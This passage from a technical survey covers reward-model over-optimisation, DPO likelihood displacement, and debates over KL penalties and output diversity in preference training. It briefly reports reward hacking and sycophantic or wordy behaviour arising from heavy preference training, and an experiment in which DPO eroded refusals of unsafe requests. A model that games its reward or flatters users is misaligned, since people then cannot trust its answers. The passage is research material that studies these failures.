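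Retraining the reward model on fresh answers helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$, assuming the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. By this formula, each added stage helps less than the last, but the gains never stop. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such a loop with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained.

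No KL value has proved safe across set-ups. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL at step 45 was 0.007 nats, though that may be per token rather than per answer. The 84 questions are a small sample, but the decline continued. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points on a separate set of 320 examples, and its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

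Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated judges because people are too slow and expensive to score a model throughout training, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out. The simulation is imperfect. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matches human choices on 75.2% of validation pairs. Gold scores also cannot reveal a fault that the gold model shares with the proxy. Lambert describes heavy preference training leaving models wordy, sycophantic or rigid even when no measurement shows reward hacking. If the gold model also gives wordy answers high scores, those scores will keep rising after human readers have begun to prefer an earlier checkpoint.

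## Direct preference optimisation: when the preferred answer becomes less likely

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often lowers the probability of the preferred answer below its value under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other answers, which raters may never have seen.

### A loss that depends only on a gap

For one pair, let $\Delta_w$ be the log ratio of the preferred answer, $\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$, and let $\Delta_l$ be the same quantity for the rejected answer. In this notation, the DPO loss and its gradient are

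$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big),\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The loss stays the same if both log ratios fall by 5 nats, but it goes down if the preferred answer's falls by 5 and the rejected answer's by 8. Training pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, but both pushes act on the same network, so the downward push can lower the preferred answer's probability too.

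Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia. The data contain one comparison, in which a rater preferred "No, it releases toxic gas" to a bare "No". The reference model assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of these answers and the remaining 0.2 to "Yes", which is not in the data. The table compares three possible results of training at β = 1.

| | "No, it releases toxic gas" (preferred) | "No" (rejected) | "Yes" (not in the data) | DPO loss | KL from reference, nats |
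|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| Model B | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.780 | 0.095 | 0.86 |
| Model C | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.996 | 0.095 | 1.58 |

In all three models, the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. Model A is what the developer wanted, but models B and C mostly output the claim that the mixture is safe.

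*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preferred responses became less likely when researchers trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs of dialogue responses. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for preferred responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected ones. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats, so training was going well by DPO's measure, but a fall of 61 nats divides a response's probability by more than $10^{26}$. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, though both averages had already fallen well below their starting values after a hundred.

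### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log probability of the preferred answers. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

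Razin and colleagues tested whether the preferred answer becomes less likely even in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with a single token to indicate whether it agreed. They trained three models with one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

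| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes"; another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
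| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other forms of "sure" |

The size of the fall in the preferred answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but that probability went to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. Gemma's "No" lost much less, but some of what it lost went to the opposite answer, "yes".

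Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, because displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in base models without SFT.

### Why similar answers cause it

A language model scores each possible next token by comparing an internal vector $h$, which represents the text so far, with a fixed-length vector $W_z$ for the token $z$. The score is the inner product of the two. To widen the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens, a DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. The score of every other token then changes by an amount proportional to

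$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

If the two tokens have similar meanings, subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what they share. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for mildness, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, 0) and "Yes" at (2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction (1, 1), since "No" disagrees less strongly and is milder. The scores change by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but only the score for "Yes" rises. With only these three tokens, "No" loses probability whenever "Yes" starts out more than half as likely as "Never".

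Razin and colleagues extend the argument to longer answers by adding up the internal vectors at every position in an answer. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums for the preferred and rejected answers, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The researchers tested this by training models separately on sets of 512 pairs, taken at five points from the lowest scores to the highest. On UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, ranking the sets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model, and preferred answers in the lowest-scoring sets became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one, because a longer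 answer adds more vectors to the first term of the score.

A preferred answer's probability also depends on the other pairs in the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but it also made answers similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. Across thousands of pairs, such side effects can make a preferred answer less likely even if the update on its own pair makes it more likely.

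### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic task, training models to refuse unsafe requests. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over other responses. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

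After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, since refusal was the only training objective.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so these pairs resembled "No" and "Never". The loss lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and probability moved to compliant responses. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant responses, caused the same decline in refusals.

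Razin and colleagues found that the best remedy was to discard data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also avoided displacement. A developer who samples both responses in each pair from an already well-behaved model is therefore likely to collect many pairs that cause displacement.

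### Why the built-in KL limit does not prevent it

The derivation of DPO starts from an objective with a KL penalty, and with complete knowledge of people's preferences the loss would enforce it. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the optimum as

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\times\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

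where $p$ is the share of judgments that favour $y_w$. As long as raters sometimes disagree, this is a finite target, and such targets for every pair of possible answers would determine the whole distribution.

But many data sets contain only one judgment per pair, which makes $p$ equal to 1 and the target infinite. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the solutions in this case do not depend on the reference model. A solution has to drive the rejected answer's probability to zero while the preferred answer keeps some probability, however little. The reference model still matters in practice because training starts from it and developers stop training early. Early stopping limits how far the model moves, but it doesn't determine which answers gain probability.

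The loss also provides no protection for answers outside the data. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show this by deriving DPO from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers that appear in the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{data}}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

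Moving probability to an unseen answer now incurs no penalty. Let $\hat r$ be the highest reward of any unseen answer, and let $t$ be the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for an answer in the data. As long as unseen answers keep some probability at the optimum, a small transfer between the two answers must leave the objective unchanged, which gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta(\log t+1)=\hat r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=e^{(r(x,y)-\hat r)/\beta-1}$$

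If some unseen answer is at least as good as $y$, then $t$ is at most $1/e$, or 0.37, so the preferred answer loses at least 63% of its probability. This condition is easy to meet because the data usually contain only two of the enormous number of possible answers to a prompt. Yet subtracting one reward from another cancels $\hat r$ and the 1, leaving exactly the ordinary DPO loss. The loss is therefore the same whether the penalty covers all answers or only those in the data. This proves that DPO permits displacement, but it doesn't prove that training always reaches such a solution.

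Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and a broad family of similar losses have a related drawback. Suppose the reference model already matches human preferences on some prompts but not on others. Under mild assumptions, if minimising the loss brings the model closer to human preferences where it fell short, it must move the model away from them where it already matched. The loss applies the same pressure to every prompt, including those where the model did not need to change.

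### Changing the loss

Several methods change the loss so that it is no longer the same for models A, B and C. The table gives each model's loss at β = 1 under DPO and three of these methods.

| Loss | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, weight 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.256 | 0.647 |
| DPO-Shift, with the rejected log ratio multiplied by 0.75 | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.446 |
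| Chi-squared preference optimisation | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.094 |

The simplest change is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer, $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, which grows as that answer becomes less likely. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering the data raised the rates more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also used the term and found that the preferred answers' likelihood fell little, if at all, yet the model still got worse at tasks that the preference training did not target. Keeping the preferred answers likely is therefore not enough to preserve a model's other abilities. Those experiments included no run without the term, so they cannot show how much displacement it prevented.

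The likelihood term also brings back the weakness of imitation, because it trains the model to copy the better of two answers even when both are poor, as with some of the Reddit summaries. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a different term, meant to keep the combined probability of the two answers constant. In the bleach example that total starts at 0.80, and only model A preserves it. This lets probability move from the rejected to the preferred answer without rewarding further imitation, but it also discourages moving probability from a poor pair to better answers.

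Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected answer instead. They multiply its log ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-f\,\Delta_l)\big)$$

If both log ratios fall by 5 nats and $f$ is 0.75, the quantity in brackets falls by 1.25β, so a shared decline now raises the loss. The preferred answer can still become less likely if the rejected answer's probability falls far enough to compensate.

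Yang and colleagues attribute displacement largely to near-duplicate answers. In one UltraFeedback pair, the preferred answer includes "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected one leaves out "the protagonist" and "a". An update that makes the rejected answer less likely will probably make the preferred one less likely too. The researchers compared a single DPO-Shift update with a single DPO update, using Llama 3 8B after SFT. The weaker DPO-Shift update left the preferred answer more likely than the DPO update did for 71.4% of test pairs, and left a smaller gap between the two answers for 81.7%.

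A smaller $f$ protects the preferred answer more but makes the model worse at ranking the pair correctly, so Yang and colleagues recommend values close to 1. They report that models trained this way can beat DPO on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades, and in direct comparisons of answers. *ACPO* (2026) also treats the two answers asymmetrically, in models that respond to images. ACPO kept the preferred answer's log ratio at a steady high level, whereas under ordinary DPO it rose at first and dropped markedly after step 1,000, so a short test run could miss displacement.

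Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) targets the weakness of the KL penalty itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2$$

KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. In the earlier catastrophic Goodhart example, where answers rise from one in a billion to 1%, the KL is 0.15 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 50,000. χPO changes one line of DPO's code, replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ for each probability ratio $z$. It also clips extreme values.

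With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000, while under χPO the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the target model, whereas for DPO it depends on how well they cover every model that training might produce. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a network that can represent the optimum. They also show that DPO with an SFT term lacks χPO's guarantee for realistic language models, although the version they analyse raises the likelihood of samples from the reference model, not only of preferred answers.

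χPO does not rule out displacement. The added $z$ matters when the preferred answer is fairly likely but almost vanishes once its ratio is tiny, which is why model C's loss in the table is nearly the same under χPO as under DPO. Pipano and colleagues' argument about unseen answers points the same way. Under a χPO penalty that covers only the data, the preferred answer can still fall to 57% of its reference probability, compared with 37% for DPO. Their own method, SquaredPO, replaces $\log z$ with $(\log z)/z$, which raises this limit to 100%. They prove that a loss has to meet this condition to prevent displacement, but not that meeting it is enough.

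To compare the three losses, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each one on pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's summaries of 512 posts against the starting model's.

| Passes through the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% ± 1.0 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 50.8% ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 45.0% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 50.6% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 34.7% ± 1.3 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 51.0% ± 0.7 |

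The alternatives prevented most or all of the damage from long training, but no method improved much on the starting model. Stopping DPO after one pass did as well as anything else. The researchers used standard DPO settings for every method, so tuning might help the two alternatives. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after correcting for the number of tests. That is a reason to be cautious about small reported gains, though a general comparison may miss rare failures such as the loss of refusals.

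### When a fall is expected or harmless

Some fall in the preferred answers' likelihood can be a mathematical consequence of any change at all. Developers often run SFT on the preferred answers before DPO. If the reference model fits those answers well, they are in effect samples from it, and their average log ratio after training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

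This is zero if the model has not changed and negative otherwise, so the average must fall even if every change is an improvement.

"Preferred" also means only that an answer is better than one other answer. In the earlier three-answer example of the reward-tilted reference, B beats A but C is better than both. At β = 0.25, perfect training cuts B's probability from 0.25 to 0.08 because most of the probability should go to C. DPO trained on the pair of A and B might produce the same fall, but its training data would not show that C was good. Whether the freed probability goes to a better answer then depends on how the network generalises. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), it can concentrate on outputs in which the model was already confident. That may be safe when those outputs are good, but harmful when the training was meant to correct them.

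After the first pass through the data in Pipano and colleagues' experiment, many preferred summaries had already become less likely, yet DPO scored about as well as the methods that limited the fall. Quality declined later, as displacement continued. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three. The figure was 36% for a smaller Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, so probability does not always fall this steadily.

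*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, early in training, models that gave the recorded answers less probability wrote more varied outputs and won more comparisons, though too much variety made the outputs worse. Models that kept a higher likelihood did better on two tests of factual recall. These results fit the difference between open-ended tasks and tasks with few right answers. A Reddit post has many good summaries, so a model can abandon the recorded one and still write well, but a factual question may have only one correct answer, and probability taken from it mostly goes to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues likewise suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO has frequently improved models.

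## A model rewarded for writing “Paris”: should the original distribution be kept?

If only the quality of each answer matters, an answer in the training data can lose probability to equally good ones without harm. Some researchers think the original spread of answers is also worth keeping, and a simple experiment shows why. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Many ordinary sentences contain the word, and repeating it earned no extra reward. The model still learned to repeat it as often as it could, and its outputs lost most of their variety.

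A model that often repeats "Paris" is less likely to leave the word out of a text altogether. If it writes "Paris" with probability 0.1 at each of 20 positions, it leaves the word out of 12% of its texts. If the probability rises to 0.5, it leaves the word out about once in a million texts. Each increase raises the average reward, which doesn't depend on whether the text still makes sense.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that such collapse comes from a flaw in reward maximisation itself. The expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, so any probability on the second-best text lowers it. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent the collapse, because the collapsed model is the optimum. They cite earlier reports of less fluent and less varied output in translation,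 summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code.

The "Paris" experiment illustrates this argument imperfectly, because many texts tie for the top score. A model that wrote varied, sensible sentences about Paris would also be optimal. The objective therefore did not require the repetition, which resulted from the path training took. The argument applies more directly to a reward model, which rarely gives two answers exactly the same score.

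### The penalty as a prior

With a KL penalty, the optimum is the reward-tilted reference. In the "Paris" experiment, tilting would multiply the probability of every text containing the word by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. If the reference model mentions Paris in one text in 10,000, the optimal model would do so in 69% of texts at β = 0.1 and in 99.998% at β = 0.05. Texts that contain the word keep their relative frequencies, so a text that repeats "Paris" 20 times is as rare among them as before.

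Rejection sampling gives the same distribution and makes the link with Bayesian updating easier to see. Draw a text from the reference model and keep it with probability

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If the text is not kept, draw again. The kept texts follow the reward-tilted reference exactly. At β = 0.1, a text without "Paris" survives about once in 22,000 draws. The optimum is therefore the reference model's distribution conditioned on a text having survived, much as a Bayesian conditions a prior on evidence.

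Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that this justifies the penalty in principle, beyond the fact that it works. It also separates choosing a target distribution from getting a network to approximate it. Training can fail because the target does not describe what people want, or because the network does not reach the target. For a strict rule, such as never swearing, the target can be the reference distribution with all forbidden texts removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. (The paper's formula for this case mistakenly keeps only the texts with curses.) Developers can train a network to approximate this target, or sample from it by discarding the reference model's unacceptable outputs.

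Their main evidence for crediting the KL term comes from two cases. Maximising reward without the term leads to collapse. Generative distributional control, a method from Khalifa and colleagues, minimises the KL divergence from a target distribution to the model and does not maximise reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe its results as comparable to those of penalised reinforcement learning. This supports using a target distribution, but it does not establish that the best target is a tilted version of the original distribution.

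The Bayesian reading also leaves β unexplained. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data determine how strong the evidence is, but here the developer decides by choosing β. A Bradley–Terry reward gap is the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to another. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the reference odds by a single rater's odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference odds by the rater's odds to the tenth power, as if ten independent raters had all made the same choice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

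They also could not explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training. One possible explanation is that the reference model's rewards were roughly normally distributed, which gives the same square-root relation as in the over-optimisation experiments.

### The case for giving the best answer

One objection raised in an online discussion of the paper is that a model that has to answer once should give the answer with the highest expected value, not pick one at random. If three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, any mixture of them is worth less on average than always giving the third. One participant argued that a weather forecaster should spread probability over several outcomes, but someone who knows the shortest path through a maze gains nothing by sometimes recommending the second shortest.

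Randomness can help when a model makes several attempts, but the critics answered this point too. Suppose exactly one of three solutions to a problem is right, and the probability of being right is 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. The table gives the chance that at least one of two attempts is right.

| Strategy for two attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Give A both times | 50% |
| Choose A or B by a fair coin toss each time | 60% |
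| Give A, then B | 80% |

Choosing randomly between A and B is better than repeating one of them, but half the pairs of attempts would still contain the same solution twice. A model that could see its first attempt, and was rewarded for solving the problem when that attempt failed, would learn to give A and then B. Its answers would differ even though its policy at each step was deterministic. The critics therefore proposed making variety part of the reward whenever a developer wants it. Staying close to web text is an odd way to get ten different answers from ten parallel runs, since web text has whatever variety its writers happened to produce.

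Kirk, then a doctoral student working on reinforcement learning, wrote that the paper had not justified treating collapse as bad in itself. Collapse onto a bad output is harmful, and early collapse can stop a model from finding better answers. Neither point shows that a model should avoid settling on the best output once it has found it. He regarded the KL penalty as a hack that helps optimisation, though he accepted that the tilted distribution might turn out to be what people had wanted.

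Kirk also raised the case of a model that uses a search engine or talks to a person. What happens next depends on the replies the model gets as well as on its own text, so the task looks more like choosing actions than reproducing a distribution of documents. He was mainly interested in language models as stand-ins for future systems that act over many steps, and he thought an optimal policy was the right aim for those systems.

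These critics still saw practical uses for a KL penalty. It keeps the model exploring, and it makes the model's outputs change more slowly, so that developers can update the reward model before the policy moves into text where the scores are unreliable. On this view, staying close to the original distribution is a stopgap until the reward captures what people want. Another participant expected many methods to work as long as they change the model only slightly. These included PPO with no explicit penalty, because PPO already limits each update. The reply was that such limits are implicit KL penalties and can still be read as updating a prior.

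Later practice partly supports the practical view. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the models learn. Developers have since brought regularisation back for training with large-scale tool use, but they now use it to limit drift from the sampling distribution, that of the model version that generated the training answers. Staying close to that version can keep updates stable, but because it changes throughout training, this does not preserve the distribution of web text or of the SFT model over a long run.

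### What closeness protects

The critics assume that developers can trust the reward. Korbak replied that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and that text written by people contains much of the knowledge, reasoning and values that a developer wants. If that text is already close to what people prefer, the reward model only has to correct it. It then needs to be accurate only on fairly ordinary text, which is easier than being accurate on every possible string of tokens. This is a reason to keep some weight on the original distribution, just as a Bayesian keeps some weight on the prior when the evidence is doubtful.

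How well a low reference probability protects against reward model mistakes depends heavily on β. Suppose a nonsense answer has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above every sensible answer. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the nonsense appears about once in 2,000 samples. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is $e^{40}$, and the optimal model produces almost nothing else.

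In their work on catastrophic Goodhart, Kwa and colleagues show that a small KL divergence guarantees little when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, their results favour a weaker penalty. Distrust of the reward therefore justifies some caution, but how much depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

A different defence applies to models meant to predict the world, where the spread of outcomes is part of the answer. A model asked to continue a news report should give likely events high probability and unlikely ones low probability, even if readers would prefer a surprising ending. With a KL penalty, training on feedback can be read as conditioning the predictor on a certain kind of text, which leaves the relative probabilities within that kind unchanged. One participant in the discussion considered this very important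 for using human feedback safely, especially if people never become able to judge reliably whether a complex answer is true.

More than one kind of text can fit the feedback a model is conditioned on. If raters reward helpful answers, the model's outputs could be what a helpful assistant would write, or what an assistant that only pretends to be helpful would write. The reference model's probabilities determine how much weight each possibility gets, and developers have no simple way to measure those weights.

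The defence also depends on which model the drift is measured from. Korbak, Perez and Buckley's formulas use a pretrained model, so their prior is close to the pretraining text. In practice the reference is usually the SFT checkpoint. Penalising drift from that checkpoint can keep the model from producing nonsense, but it cannot restore the base model's picture of the world if SFT has already distorted it.

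Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the model is for. For an agent that must pick one action, closeness to the original text matters only if it leads to a better choice. For a predictor or a source of general knowledge, matching the distribution of human text may be part of the job. Even in tasks with one best answer, such as translation, Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that the full distribution can help to find it. Suppose three wordings of the correct translation each have a probability of 20% and a single wrong translation has 40%. The wrong translation is the most likely text, but the correct meaning has a total probability of 60%. Methods that draw many samples and look for agreement can recover the right answer, unless training has already removed the samples they need.

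### Does the penalty keep variety?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also say that the penalty explains how a model keeps the fluency and diversity of its original distribution. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim about diversity. They show that, in common settings, the target distribution puts most of its probability on a single region of high-reward answers, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a model whose answers vary little.

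Two good answers might have probabilities in the ratio 9:1 under the reference model. If their rewards are equal, the tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so the ratio stays at 9:1 for any β. If the rewards differ by only 0.1, the tilt at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by $e^{5}$, about 148. The table gives the share of the common answer when these two are the only possible answers.

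| β | Equal rewards | Common answer scores 0.1 higher | Rare answer scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 96.1% | 76.8% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 98.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 99.9% | 5.7% |

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the penalty preserves variety only by keeping those answers in their original proportions. This is usually the case with a verifiable reward, which gives every correct solution the same score. If the reference model uses one correct method 999 times as often as another, the optimal model does too, and a user who draws ten samples will almost never see the second method. Weakening the penalty makes wrong solutions rarer but does not change the ratio between the two correct methods.

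With unequal rewards, both answers stay common only within a narrow range of β. In the last column, they are equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 9, or about 0.046. Lowering β to 0.02 gives the rare answer 94% of the probability. With a reward gap of 0.1, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time. Noise in the scores alone could produce such a gap and determine which answer stays common.

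A natural response is to reverse the direction of the KL penalty. Researchers often call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ mode-seeking and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ mass-covering, because only the second punishes omissions heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition fails here, since the penalty also determines the target. With the reversed penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda(x)-r(x,y)}$$

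where $\lambda(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards still leave the ratio at 9:1. If the rare answer scores 0.1 higher, it gets 82% of the probability at β = 0.02, compared with 94% under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty is gentler in this example, but it still favours one answer heavily.

Their remedy changes the reward. It first sets a threshold for a good answer and chooses as an anchor $z$ the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. It then replaces the reward of every other good answer with

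$$\bar r(x,y)=r(x,z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Putting this into the tilted-reference formula cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so every answer above the threshold gets the same probability at the optimum. In the 9:1 case with equal rewards and β = 0.02, the rare answer needs a bonus of only 0.02 × ln 9, or about 0.044. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

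This is a version of the critics' proposal to write diversity into the reward, and it gives up some of the protection that Korbak wanted from the prior. Above the threshold, the reference model no longer makes strange answers less likely than ordinary ones. If the reward model wrongly scores nonsense above the threshold, the new reward makes it as likely as a good answer. The remedy is therefore safest where a check is hard to fool, such as a test of whether a program or proof is correct. The new reward equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so a method that can be written in a thousand ways may still be more likely than one that can be written in ten.

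### When raters are divided

A reward gap can also come from disagreement between people, with neither answer being better. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) study this case in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, while the reference model gives them equal probability. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At β = 0.1 the optimal odds are

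$$\Big(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\Big)^{1/0.1}=1.5^{10}\approx 58$$

and A gets about 98% of the probability. The reward model has described the raters correctly and training has reached its exact optimum, yet a view held by 40% of them appears in fewer than 2% of the answers. Direct preference optimisation has the same target, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose there is a right answer and each rater independently finds it 60% of the time. If 30 of 50 raters choose A and 20 choose B, the evidence favours A by odds of $1.5^{30-20}$, also about 58 to 1. The model should then be about 98% sure of A, because many weak judgments add up to strong evidence. But if the question is which of two poems is better, or how to weigh liberty against equality, adding raters only measures the 60–40 split more precisely,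 without making the minority wrong. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two situations by the size of the majority alone.

The remedy treats the two parts of the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the term for likelihood under the reference, separately. The ordinary penalty gives both the strength β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term a strength α of its own:

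$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$$

The same algebra as before gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

Raising α makes the model amplify the majority less, and at α = 1 the model reproduces the 60–40 split. But raising α also flattens the reference distribution. The last column of the table shows the effect on a strange answer that has the same reward as an ordinary one but is a million times less likely under the reference model.

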